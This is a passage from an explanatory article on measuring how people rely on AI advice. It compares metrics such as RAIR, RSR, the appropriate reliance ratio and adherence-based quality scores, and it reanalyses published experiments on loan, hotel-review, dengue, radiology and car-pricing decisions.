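| Logic questions | Control | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 | 0.10 |
| | Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62* | 0.27 |
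| | Highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62* | 1.35 | 0.14 |
| | Implicit answer | 0.58 | 0.63* | 1.54 | 0.21 |
| Estimates, weight above 0.01 | Control | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 0.06 |
| | Disclaimer | 0.91 | 0.22 | 1.17 | 0.13 |
| | Highlighting | 0.93 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 0.16 |
| | Implicit answer | 0.67* | 0.43* | 1.18 | 0.10 |
| Estimates, weight above 0.5 | Control | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.32 | 0.19 |
| | Disclaimer | 0.74 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.21 |
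| | Highlighting | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1.37 | 0.22 |
| | Implicit answer | 0.45 | 0.55* | 1.01 | 0.00 |
| Estimates, weight above 0.99 | Control | 0.47 | 0.68 | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| | Disclaimer | 0.39 | 0.79* | 1.91 | 0.18 |
| | Highlighting | 0.30* | 0.77 | 1.34 | 0.07 |
| | Implicit answer | 0.34 | 0.67 | 1.03 | 0.01 |

A designer who picked the highest value of each score, ignoring statistical significance, would make these choices:

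| Score | Logic questions | Estimates, above 0.01 | Estimates, above 0.5 | Estimates, above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Control or highlighting | Control |
| RSR | Implicit answer | Implicit answer | Implicit answer | Disclaimer |
| Ratio | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Disclaimer | Disclaimer |
| RAIR + RSR − 1 | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Highlighting | Disclaimer |

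The implicit answer has the highest RSR in three of the four columns. A designer worried only about over-reliance would therefore choose it, although on the jars it made people much less likely to use good advice. At the middle threshold, RAIR fell from 0.80 to 0.45. The paper reports a p-value of 0.17 for this fall, which is implausibly high for a 35-point drop in groups of this size and may be a misprint. On the jars, people given the implicit answer also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the control group did, relative to the time they took over their first answer.

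Participants who saw plain advice, the control version, gave the highest ratings for its accuracy, its helpfulness and how confident it made them. Those who saw highlighting gave significantly lower ratings on all three.

The disclaimer looks best on the logic questions, where it is the only intervention with both a higher RAIR and a higher RSR than the control. Bo and colleagues conclude that it improved appropriate reliance on that task, but the evidence is thin. The result rests on two questions, and the p-value for the ratio is 0.04. It is the only p-value below 0.05 among twelve comparisons of ratios, and the paper does not correct for the number of tests. The p-values also appear to be one-sided, because the paper gives p = 0.5 for two groups that both score 0.80, where a two-sided test would give a value near 1. If so, a two-sided test would raise the 0.04 to about 0.08. The researchers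 also doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep working once people had seen it many times.

### Confidence after good and bad decisions

Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, before and after the advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they made the wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than when they made the right one (p = 0.02 across all groups). Among the individual groups, the difference was significant only in the highlighting group (p = 0.03), even though highlighting was meant to make people doubt the right things.

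This comparison mixes people who took the advice with people who rejected it, and confidence tended to rise more among those who took it. Bo and colleagues therefore separately analyzed the cases where participants followed the advice. In these cases, the disclaimer group's confidence rose less after bad advice than after good advice (p = 0.04). No other group showed a significant difference in that direction.

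In the jar task, only the implicit-answer group's confidence changed significantly more favourably after right decisions than after wrong ones. That difference disappeared among people who had followed the advice, so it probably came from those who rejected it. Bo and colleagues suggest that some of these people knew the advice could help but did not want to do the calculation.

The disclaimer group's result on the logic questions is encouraging because people who feel less sure after following bad advice have a reason to check it. But on the jars, the implicit answer led to better-placed confidence while making people less likely to use good advice, so designers can't assume that better-placed confidence will lead to better decisions.

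### What the ratio measures

In terms of the scores already defined, the appropriate reliance ratio is:

Appropriate reliance ratio = RAIR ÷ (1 − RSR)

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. The ratio is above 1 exactly when RAIR + RSR − 1 is above 0, so either figure shows whether people can tell good advice from bad at all.

The ratio is most useful for judging how strongly a person's decision to switch suggests that the AI was right. Doctors use the same calculation, called the positive likelihood ratio, to interpret a positive test result. Multiplying the prior odds that the AI was right by the ratio gives the odds that it was right given that the person switched. A supervisor who sees only that an employee accepted the AI's correction can use the ratio to judge how far to trust that decision.

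It does not show how often the employee accepts good corrections. Suppose a cautious user and a receptive user each disagree with the AI on 200 two-answer questions, and the AI is right on 100 and wrong on 100. The cautious user switches to the AI's answer on 10% of the questions where it is right and 1% of those where it is wrong, while the receptive user switches on 90% and 20%.

| | Cautious user | Receptive user |
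|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice | 10 | 90 |
| Switches to wrong advice | 1 | 20 |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 10 | 4.5 |
| Share of switches that were to right advice | 91% | 82% |
| Right final decisions, of 200 | 109 (54.5%) | 170 (85%) |
| RAIR + RSR − 1 | 0.09 | 0.70 |

The cautious user's ratio is more than twice the other user's, but the cautious user leaves 90 mistakes uncorrected. A designer maximising only the ratio would prefer an interface that made the second user behave like the cautious one, even though this would mean 61 fewer right decisions. The easiest way to do this may be to make advice so tiresome to use that people accept it only when it is obviously right. In signal detection terms, a stricter criterion for accepting advice raises the ratio even if sensitivity stays the same.

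Some tasks suit the cautious user better. With these numbers, they are the tasks where a switch to a wrong answer does more than about 4.2 times as much harm as a switch to a right answer does good. But the ratio doesn't account for the size of the harm or the good, so it would favour the cautious user even if the two were equal.

The ranking reverses if we divide the rejection rates instead. Campagner and colleagues list such a measure, failure detection, which divides the rate of rightly disagreeing with the AI by the rate of wrongly disagreeing with it. Applied to these disagreements, it gives the cautious user 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1 and the receptive user 0.80 ÷ 0.10 = 8.

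Ratios are also unstable when the denominator is small. If the cautious user accepted one more piece of wrong advice, their ratio would fall from 10 to 5, and if they accepted none, it would be undefined. RAIR + RSR − 1 would change by only 0.01 in either case.

The control group's estimates show a similar problem in real data. Their ratio rises from 1.07 to 1.32 to 1.45 as the threshold for counting reliance gets stricter, even though the participants and their answers are the same. RAIR + RSR − 1 also depends on the threshold, but it peaks at 0.19 at the middle threshold and falls to 0.15 at the strictest.

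A more recent experiment shows how the ratio can miss a gain in accuracy. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Participants saw the advice from the start, so the rates cover all cases, not only those where they would first have disagreed with it. Participants who saw only the overall recommendation followed 67.8% of right advice and overrode 43.8% of wrong advice. Those who also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, with an explanation for every verdict, followed 77.4% of right advice but overrode only 35.4% of wrong advice.

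Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, while the ratio stayed almost the same, at 1.21 for the plain advice and 1.20 for the fuller version. The ratio accurately reflects that participants became more willing to follow the AI without getting noticeably better at spotting its mistakes. But following it more often helped them, because the advice was usually right. A designer who looked only at the ratio would see no reason to choose the fuller version, and one who looked only at how often people overrode wrong advice would reject it.

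## A disease-screening experiment and the effect of base rates

Participants in Mishra and colleagues' car-pricing experiment gained about five percentage points of accuracy by following the AI more readily, because it was right on 75% of the cars. If it had been right on only half, the same rates of following and overriding would have given 55.8% accuracy with the plain advice and 56.4% with the fuller version, a gain of only 0.6 points.

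### Three base rates

A base rate is how often something occurs in a whole set of cases, before anyone looks at the details of a single case. Three base rates affect how well people do with advice:

- Prevalence is how common each condition is, such as the share of patients who have dengue fever.
- The AI's accuracy is the share of all cases on which it is right.
- The AI-correct share of disagreements, q, is the share of disagreement cases on which it is right.

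Prevalence affects how much to trust a particular piece of advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, by Nick von Felten and colleagues, repeats a well-known example from breast-cancer screening. In the example, 1% of women have cancer, and mammograms detect 80% of cancers and clear 90% of women without cancer. Among 1,000 women, the result is right for 899, so the test is about 90% accurate. But it flags 8 women with cancer and 99 without, so only about 7% of the flagged women have cancer. A doctor who used the test's overall accuracy to judge a positive result would greatly overestimate the chance of cancer.

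The value of q depends on the person's accuracy as well as the AI's. Suppose there are two possible answers and the errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the person gets wrong than on the others. If the AI's accuracy is a and the person's unaided accuracy is h, then:

q = a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

The top line is the share of cases where only the AI is right, and these cases count towards RAIR. The other term, h(1 − a), is the share where only the person is right, and these count towards RSR.

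| AI's accuracy | Person's accuracy | RAIR cases per 100 | RSR cases per 100 | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.5% | 22.3 | 27.8 | 44.5% |
| 80% | 70% | 24.0 | 14.0 | 63.2% |
| 86% | 55.5% | 38.3 | 7.8 | 83.1% |
| 95% | 90% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 67.9% |
| 95% | 95% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 50.0% |
| 99% | 90% | 9.9 | 0.9 | 91.7% |

When an AI that is right 95% of the time disagrees with an equally accurate person, the AI is right only half the time. Users who know the AI's accuracy but not their own therefore can't work out whose answer is more likely to be right when they disagree with it.

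### Two models for diagnosing dengue

Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people in the United Kingdom, most with little medical expertise, to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue. The participants saw ten symptoms, none of which clearly pointed to one disease. The researchers had generated the patients from symptom lists on medical websites and used them to train two models. They trained one on equal numbers of patients with each disease and the other on data in which about 90% of the patients had dengue. Such class imbalance might occur if developers collected their data during an outbreak.

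The unbalanced model was right on 95.0% of its training cases, but a program that diagnosed dengue every time would have been right on about 90% of them. On test data without the skew, the unbalanced model's accuracy was 73.2%, compared with 81.9% for the balanced model.

The researchers then drew 30 right and 30 wrong predictions at random from each model, so both models were right half the time in the experiment. Each participant judged all 120 cases in a sequential design, with the two models in random order. Before starting, participants read that the cold is the most common human disease, that influenza is common, and that dengue is "very rare", with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe.

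| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test data | 81.9% | 73.2% |
| Accuracy on the cases shown | 50% | 50% |
| Average RAIR (standard deviation) | 0.55 (0.33) | 0.12 (0.10) |
| Average RSR (standard deviation) | 0.58 (0.34) | 0.75 (0.32) |
| RAIR + RSR − 1 | 0.13 | −0.13 |

Both differences between the models were statistically significant (p < 0.001 for RAIR and p = 0.011 for RSR). Von Felten and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the unbalanced model's systematic bias, and that some then stopped relying on it even when it was right. They conclude that developers need balanced data to support appropriate reliance as well as to make their models more accurate.

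### Why equal accuracy did not produce equal reliance

The published procedure includes no feedback on individual cases, so participants could not directly learn that each model was right half of the time. They could only compare each model's advice with their own judgement and with what they had read about the diseases. Judged this way, the two models looked very different. If the unbalanced model caught nearly all the dengue patients in the test data and most of its errors were false alarms for dengue, it would have diagnosed dengue in roughly 40 of the 60 cases, although participants had just read that dengue was very rare.

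A participant who believed this description had good reason to reject most of those diagnoses, just as a doctor would doubt a single positive mammogram. But the rejection counts as a mistake under RAIR whenever the fictitious patient did have dengue. Part of the drop from 0.55 to 0.12 may therefore come from participants sensibly applying a prevalence that didn't match the cases they saw. This makes the result hard to use as evidence about aversion to AI, though it still shows that accuracy alone does not determine RAIR and RSR.

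Aversion also fails to explain the RSR. If participants had ignored the unbalanced model, they would have kept nearly all their right answers, and the RSR would have been close to 1. But on average they gave up a quarter of their right answers, while accepting only 12% of the corrections they needed. General distrust would have lowered both rates, so it can't explain why participants abandoned right answers more often than they accepted right advice.

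Over the 60 cases, the initial decisions participants made before seeing the model's advice also shifted towards dengue with the unbalanced model and away from it with the balanced one. The researchers call the shift towards dengue a compound human–AI bias, in which the skewed advice makes people neglect the base rate of a rare disease. They acknowledge that other mechanisms, such as anchoring on the advice, could explain some of it.

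RAIR and RSR can't measure this kind of influence. Someone who has picked up the model's habit of diagnosing dengue will often agree with it from the start, and both scores exclude cases of initial agreement. A sequential design assumes that the initial decision is what the person would have thought without the AI, which is no longer quite true after dozens of cases with the same AI.

### The 0.33 chance line

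Von Felten and colleagues also sorted participants into four types by whether each score was above or below 0.33, which they treat as the chance level because there were three possible diagnoses. With the balanced model, they classed 20 people as "collaborative" (both scores above 0.33), 11 as reliant on the AI and 7 as self-reliant. They don't explain what happened to the other 8 of the 46 participants. With the unbalanced model, they classed 39 as self-reliant, 6 as "non-reliant" (both scores below 0.33) and nobody as collaborative.

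Someone who chose the final diagnosis at random from all three would score 0.33. But people who have just given an answer and seen a different one mostly choose between those two. If they toss a coin, their RAIR and RSR will both be about 0.5, which puts them in the collaborative group even though they can't tell good advice from bad. If they switch at random in 20% of disagreements, their RAIR will be 0.2 and their RSR 0.8, which puts them in the self-reliant group.

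All of these people have scores that add up to 1, so a better test of discrimination is whether RAIR + RSR exceeds 1. Someone who scores 0.4 on both would count as collaborative but would do worse than a coin toss. The threshold is lower if people sometimes choose the third diagnosis. Someone who does this at random in 13% of disagreements, and otherwise picks blindly between their own answer and the AI's, will have scores that add up to 0.87. The sum for the unbalanced model is also 0.87, so its participants may have shown no discrimination, or slightly worse than none. The sum for the balanced model is 1.13, which suggests a modest ability to recognise right advice.

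### How q changes the value of the same behaviour

In the loan example, accuracy when the person and the AI initially disagreed was q × RAIR + (1 − q) × RSR. Cases where the person should switch have weight q and those where they should not have weight 1 − q, so the same RAIR and RSR can give very different accuracy as q changes.

A user with the loan officer's scores has an RAIR of 0.50 and an RSR of 0.75. If q is 0.5, this user gets 62.5% of disagreements right, compared with 50% for someone who always follows the AI. If q is 0.9, the same user gets only 52.5% right, compared with 90% for always following the AI.

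The switch fraction rises from 37.5% to 47.5% between these two situations, even though the user responds to right and wrong advice the same way in both. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines a person's level of reliance as this fraction, so reliance levels can differ between two studies just because q differs.

A designer also should not simply aim for users who follow the AI as often as it is right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right in two-thirds of cases and people who follow it in two-thirds of cases. Their accuracy could be 100% if they override only its mistakes, or 33.3% if they override only correct advice. If they choose at random which advice to follow, they will be right 55.6% of the time, less than the 66.7% they would get by following all of it.

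### When a person's judgement is worth having

We can rewrite the two conditions for complementary performance as limits on q, because A ÷ P is the same as q ÷ (1 − q) when there are two possible answers:

q ÷ (1 − q) < RSR ÷ (1 − RAIR) (to beat always following)

q ÷ (1 − q) > (1 − RSR) ÷ RAIR (to beat never following)

The left-hand side is the odds that the AI is right in a disagreement. In the condition for beating "always following", the right-hand side is the failure-detection ratio that Campagner and colleagues list. In the other condition, it is 1 divided by Bo and colleagues' appropriate reliance ratio. The two ratios ranked the cautious and receptive users differently because each sets a different end of the range of q in which both conditions hold and the user's judgement therefore helps. This range exists only if RAIR + RSR is greater than 1.

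The table below applies the conditions to the loan officer, the hotel-review experiment and the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. In those datasets, the AI disagreed with people and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. The values of q for the hotel reviews assume independent errors.

| Decisions | RAIR | RSR | Range of q where judgement helps | Actual or estimated q | Most accurate policy |
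|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 33.3% to 60.0% | 64.7% | Always follow the AI |
| Hotel reviews, advice only | 0.30 | 0.72 | 48.7% to 50.5% | 44.5% | Never follow the AI |
| Hotel reviews, highlighted words | 0.39 | 0.69 | 44.0% to 53.2% | 46.2% | Use own judgement |
| Ten datasets | 0.34 | 0.80 | 37.0% to 54.8% | 61.8% | Always follow the AI |

The control group's range in the hotel-review study was less than two points wide, so its judgement about the advice would have been useful in almost no mix of cases.

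Berger and colleagues also tested an arrangement that ranks badly on RSR but does well at the actual q. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by pairing people's existing unaided answers. The tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong, compared with 80% for people who received the advice directly.

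With q at 61.8%, these figures imply that the tiebreaker is right in about 62% of disagreements and the advised person in about 52%. The advised person would be right more often only if q fell below about 47%. Tiebreaking was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points overall, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

A person can also improve their final accuracy by changing their threshold for switching, without getting better at judging advice. With the loan officer's d′ of 0.67 and a q of 64.7%, the best threshold would give an RAIR of about 0.89 and an RSR of about 0.29. Final accuracy over the 100 applications would rise from 78% to about 81%, slightly better than the AI alone. A designer with a target for RSR would reject this change, because the officer would accept 71% of the wrong advice in disagreements, up from 25%.

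The officer could make most of this improvement just by learning the value of q. Correcting a user's beliefs helps most when the AI is right in well over half of the disagreements and the user doesn't know it. When q is close to 50%, knowing it doesn't help the user decide which side to favour, and only better discrimination can raise accuracy.

### Applying the hotel-review scores to the real classifier

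The hotel-review classifier was right on 86% of its test data, but on only half of the reviews that Schemmer and colleagues selected. We can use Berger and colleagues' formula for advised decisions to estimate how the control group would have done if the classifier had been right 86% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that people keep any answer the AI confirms. We also have to assume that participants' RAIR and RSR would have stayed the same.

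| Outcome | Share of reviews | Share that end up right | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 47.7% | 100% | 47.7% |
| Only the person right at first | 7.8% | 71.87% (RSR) | 5.6% |
| Only the AI right at first | 38.3% | 29.59% (RAIR) | 11.3% |
| Both wrong at first | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 64.6% |

In use, the same reluctance to switch would give a final accuracy of about 65%, 21 points below the 86% from always following the classifier. In the experiment, it lowered accuracy very little. Always following the classifier would have given 50%, slightly less than the 53.94% that the control group achieved.

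The highlighted words would also matter more. If both groups had started with the control group's unaided accuracy, the explanation group's RAIR and RSR would have given it an advantage of 1.4 points on the experiment's mix of cases and 3.4 points on the real mix. The advantage is larger on the real mix because the rise in RAIR applies to 38 of every 100 reviews instead of 22.

Independence probably doesn't hold exactly. In Berger and colleagues' data, the tiebreakers did much worse on disagreements where the AI was wrong, which suggests that people and AI find some of the same cases hard. Suppose the control group was right on 66% of the reviews that the classifier got right and 45% of those it got wrong, for the same average of 55.5%. Its final accuracy with the real classifier would then be about 70%, still far below 86%.

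### Would people behave the same way with a better AI?

The assumption that RAIR and RSR would stay the same is harder to defend, because people usually rely more on an AI when they learn that it is right more often. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, which would earn them 50 cents each time it succeeded.

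| Errors seen | Average bid | Value of using the tool if it kept succeeding at the observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 of 10 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 of 10 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The bids moved in the right direction, but by only 6 cents when the value changed by 20 cents. The gap between bid and value was largest for the most accurate tool. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own skill. Even so, the results suggest that the hotel-review participants would follow an 86% accurate classifier more often than a 50% accurate one, though not as often as they should.

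Research on visual search, in which people look for targets such as weapons in images of luggage or tumours in scans, offers a clue about what would change. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons between searches where targets were rare and searches where about half the images contained one. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one. Their threshold for doing so shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller.

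If advice works the same way, users would accept advice more readily from a more accurate AI. This would raise their RAIR and lower their RSR, but their d′ would stay about the same. Researchers who apply scores from an experiment to a product would then do better to keep d′ fixed and let the threshold vary.

However, the threshold may not move if people never find out whether the AI was right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people got feedback after every image than when they got none. Without feedback, the hotel-review participants could have learned especially little about the classifier's accuracy from how often it agreed with them. They were right only 55.5% of the time, so they would initially agree with the 86% accurate classifier on about 54% of reviews. Few people would notice the difference between that and the 50% agreement in the experiment.

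People can also misjudge a change in the quality of advice. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had participants classify images with mock AI advice that got worse partway through. Participants reported trusting the advice more after it got worse. A company that improves its AI therefore can't assume that users will notice and adjust. It may have to tell them how often the AI is right, ideally in cases where they disagree with it.

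### Why accurate AI makes self-reliance hard to measure

As an AI gets more accurate, there are fewer cases in which a person could show self-reliance. If the AI is 95% accurate, the person is 90% accurate, and their errors are independent, there are only 4.5 RSR cases in every hundred. There are fewer if the two tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a person who is right on only half of the AI's errors will have 2.5.

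In a study with 16 cases per participant, like the hotel-review experiment, 48% of participants would have no RSR. Someone with four eligible cases can only score 0, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so a single lapse of attention lowers the score by 25 points. To give each participant about 30 eligible cases, a researcher would need to show them nearly 670 cases. Errors in the recorded correct answers could also distort a score based on so few eligible cases.

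Statistical corrections don't solve this. For people with perfect scores, Caruso and colleagues used a common rule that replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases. With four cases, a perfect RSR becomes 87.5%. With one case, the rule gives 50% whether the person kept the right answer or abandoned it, which erases the only information available. Researchers can pool the cases from all participants to get a steadier average, but they then learn little about how individuals differ.

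Experimenters address this by showing people many wrong predictions. Even with half of the advice wrong, von Felten and colleagues used 120 cases per person. The extra errors also change q and may change how people behave.

A researcher who does this can still estimate accuracy in use by reweighting, as in the hotel-review example. Besides RAIR and RSR, the calculation requires the AI's accuracy on real cases and people's unaided accuracy, measured separately for cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong. The researcher can then run a trial with the real mix of cases to check whether people's threshold for switching has moved. The switch fraction is the easiest measure for this, because it uses every disagreement and can be calculated without knowing the correct answers.

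## Scoring reliance when users see the advice before deciding

Researchers can calculate the switch fraction without knowing the correct answers, but they need an initial decision, and many working systems don't collect one. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* evaluated one such AI system, which radiologists consult while they read scans. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, note that showing the recommendation immediately simplifies the work and can save time. Yet in the research that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, this concurrent design appeared only four times, compared with 20 times for the sequential design.

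Suppose the bank showed its loan officer the AI's forecast alongside each application, and the officer's final decisions stayed the same. The bank would still know that 80 decisions matched the AI's and 78 were right, but not that the officer would have given 66 of the matching answers unaided. An officer who would have agreed with the AI on only 50 applications unaided, and who deferred to it on 30 more, could produce the same record. RAIR, RSR and the switch fraction are all calculated by dividing by a number of initial disagreements, which can't be observed in a concurrent design.

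### Does asking for an initial decision change the final one?

Asking users for an initial decision reveals the AI's influence but can also change it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's estimates together with the image. The other eight recorded provisional diagnoses before seeing the estimates and could then revise them.

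Those eight rarely did, changing 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, equal to about 5% of the number that had initially disagreed with the AI. A researcher with only this figure would wrongly conclude that the radiologists almost ignored the AI. The AI flagged any finding it scored at 60% or more. In the group that saw its estimates from the start, crossing that threshold raised the chance of a radiologist reporting the finding by 24 percentage points, compared with 11 points in the other group.

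The stronger influence helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, radiologists who saw the estimates immediately were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for the other group. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Overall accuracy was 91% and 90% respectively, both below the 93% that someone would have scored by reporting nothing, since only 7% of the findings were present.

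Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, found a clearer benefit from deciding first. Physicians who received advice after an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, followed by those who saw it alongside the clinical information, and then those who received no advice. The physicians thought aloud as they worked, and those who had already made a diagnosis processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong. Their initial diagnoses also made this ability measurable.

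The veterinary radiologists may have been less willing to reconsider a diagnosis they had already made. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation doctors, argues that advice given after a doctor has made a judgement invites comparison with that judgement and can feel like a threat to senior experts. People can also anchor on the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts ended up on average about halfway between their own baseline assessment and the AI's, whether or not moving towards the AI improved their answer.

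Tejeda and colleagues found little difference between the concurrent and sequential designs. Their crowd workers sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories with help from one of three classifiers. Average accuracy with advice was 57%, 62% and 68% in the concurrent design and 56%, 61% and 65% in the sequential one, and a statistical test found no evidence of a difference. These participants learned the correct answer after every image, which many professionals never do. The effect of deciding first evidently depends on the setting, so a designer can't assume that scores from a sequential experiment will apply to a concurrent product.

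### The range of accuracy at a given level of adherence

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) propose a framework that does not require users' initial decisions. They chose the concurrent design, in which users see the advice before deciding, because people often make real decisions without first forming an unaided judgement, and because people may anchor on their first answer. The framework separates how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. The first quantity, adherence (A), is the same as the agreement fraction.

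With two possible answers, every decision belongs to one of four groups. The numbers below are the loan officer's.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person follows the advice | Correct adherence: 69 | Wrong adherence: 11 | A = 80 |
| Person overrides the advice | Wrong override: 11 | Correct override: 9 | 20 |
| Total | p = 80 | 20 | 100 |

If p is the AI's accuracy, these totals limit the final accuracy. Adherence is correct adherence plus wrong adherence, and p is correct adherence plus wrong overrides. Subtracting one from the other gives:

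A − p = wrong adherence − wrong overrides

The error rate is the share of wrong adherence plus the share of wrong overrides, so it is at least the difference between the two shares, which is |A − p|.

The lower limit comes from the right decisions in the same way. The AI's errors, 1 − p, consist of wrong adherence and correct overrides, so:

A − (1 − p) = correct adherence − correct overrides

These two groups make up all the right decisions, so final accuracy is at least |A + p − 1|. Together, the limits are:

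|A + p − 1| ≤ final accuracy ≤ 1 − |A − p|

If an AI is right on seven of ten cases and a person follows it on seven, the person's final accuracy can range from 40%, if they override three right answers, to 100%, if they override the three mistakes.

Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as A greater than p and under-reliance as A less than p. By this definition the loan officer neither over-relies nor under-relies, despite following wrong advice 11 times and rejecting correct advice 11 times. A perfect score requires adherence to equal the AI's accuracy, but that equality guarantees only that the two kinds of error are equally common.

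The same table shows when a person improves on the AI. Final accuracy is correct adherence plus correct overrides, so:

Final accuracy − p = correct overrides − wrong overrides

People beat the AI exactly when their correct overrides outnumber their wrong ones. The loan officer made 9 correct overrides and 11 wrong ones, so the officer's accuracy is two points below the AI's. In Mishra and colleagues' car-pricing experiment, which used a concurrent design, participants with the fuller advice made about 9 correct and 17 wrong overrides per 100 cars. They were more accurate than participants with the plain advice, but still eight points below the AI.

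Overriding too often can make it impossible to beat the AI. If the AI is right on 90 of 100 cases and a person overrides it on more than 20, at most 10 of those overrides can be correct, so more than 10 must be wrong. A person who follows too much advice can still beat the AI, provided they override it at least once.

People can also beat the AI by luck when they make few decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if seven of the AI's ten recommendations are right, a person who follows seven of the ten at random has an 18.3% chance of outscoring the AI.

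### Equal accuracy from different behaviour

Schoeffer and colleagues use an invented example to show why accuracy alone can mislead a designer. Users of an AI that is right 70% of the time at first blindly follow half of its advice. Two explanations then each raise the users' accuracy by the same amount.

| Per 100 cases | No explanation | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct adherence | 35 | 30 | 60 |
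| Wrong adherence | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Correct overrides | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong overrides | 35 | 40 | 10 |
| Adherence | 50% | 30% | 90% |
| Final accuracy | 50% | 60% | 60% |

With the first explanation, users catch every mistake but also reject more than half of the right advice. They can recognise some advice as right, and might do much better if they learned how often the AI is right. With the second explanation, they catch no mistakes, and every override makes the result worse. Stopping them from overriding would raise accuracy to 70% but leave them with no role in the decision. A bank that employs people to catch its model's errors would have good reason to prefer the first explanation, even though final accuracy is the same with both.

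The researchers define a quality score, Q, to summarise how well people choose. Q is 0 when accuracy is the lowest possible for a given level of adherence and 1 when it is the highest possible. The researchers then apply the framework to published experiments. The first two rows below come from an experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan on static and interactive explanations, in which the AI was right 67.4% of the time. The other three come from an experiment by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, in which the AI was right 57.1% of the time. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

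| Condition | Adherence | Final accuracy | Q | Q if people chose blindly | Adherence to right advice minus adherence to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static explanations | 85.9% | 61.5% | 0.29 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| Interactive explanations | 87.9% | 60.7% | 0.22 | 0.33 | −0.06 |
| No explanation | 59.6% | 59.5% | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Task-relevant features highlighted | 61.0% | 56.9% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
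| Gendered features highlighted | 56.5% | 58.0% | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Final accuracy varies by less than five points across the table, but people's use of the advice differs greatly. People in the first experiment followed nearly all the advice and showed no ability to tell when it was wrong. Those in the second followed much less of it and were somewhat better than chance at choosing which advice to follow. In that experiment, highlighting task-relevant features made people follow more advice and highlighting gendered features made them follow less, but accuracy fell slightly in both cases.

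The Q score for choosing blindly varies with the AI's accuracy. When adherence is higher than that accuracy, for example, the score equals 1 − p. Part of the gap in Q between the two experiments therefore comes from the different AIs, although Schoeffer and colleagues describe Q as independent of the AI's accuracy and therefore comparable across studies. The last column avoids this problem because blind choice always scores 0 there.

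Neither figure isolates how well people judge advice, because in a concurrent design, knowledge of the task can look like skill at evaluating the AI. Someone who never looked at the advice but was right on 58.5% of cases would agree with 58.5% of the right advice and 41.5% of the wrong advice, if their errors were independent of the AI's. The difference is 0.17, the same as for the group that saw no explanation.

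The researchers also reanalysed Tejeda and colleagues' data and found that the sequential design brought adherence closer to the AI's average accuracy of 59.1%, but final accuracy was slightly lower. Tejeda and colleagues did not count this gap as evidence of a difference. Either way, bringing adherence closer to the AI's accuracy did not improve the decisions.

### Estimating acceptance by comparing groups

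A researcher can estimate how often people accept advice in a concurrent design by comparing advised people with a group that receives no advice. Berger and colleagues did this for four of their ten datasets, in which different people made the decisions with and without AI. For each case, they divided the change in agreement with the AI by the potential for change, which is the share of the unaided group that disagreed with the AI. If 60% of unaided people disagree with the AI about a hotel review and 39% of advised people do, the estimated acceptance rate is 21 ÷ 60, or 35%. The average of these rates estimates RAIR for cases where the AI was right and 1 − RSR for cases where it was wrong.

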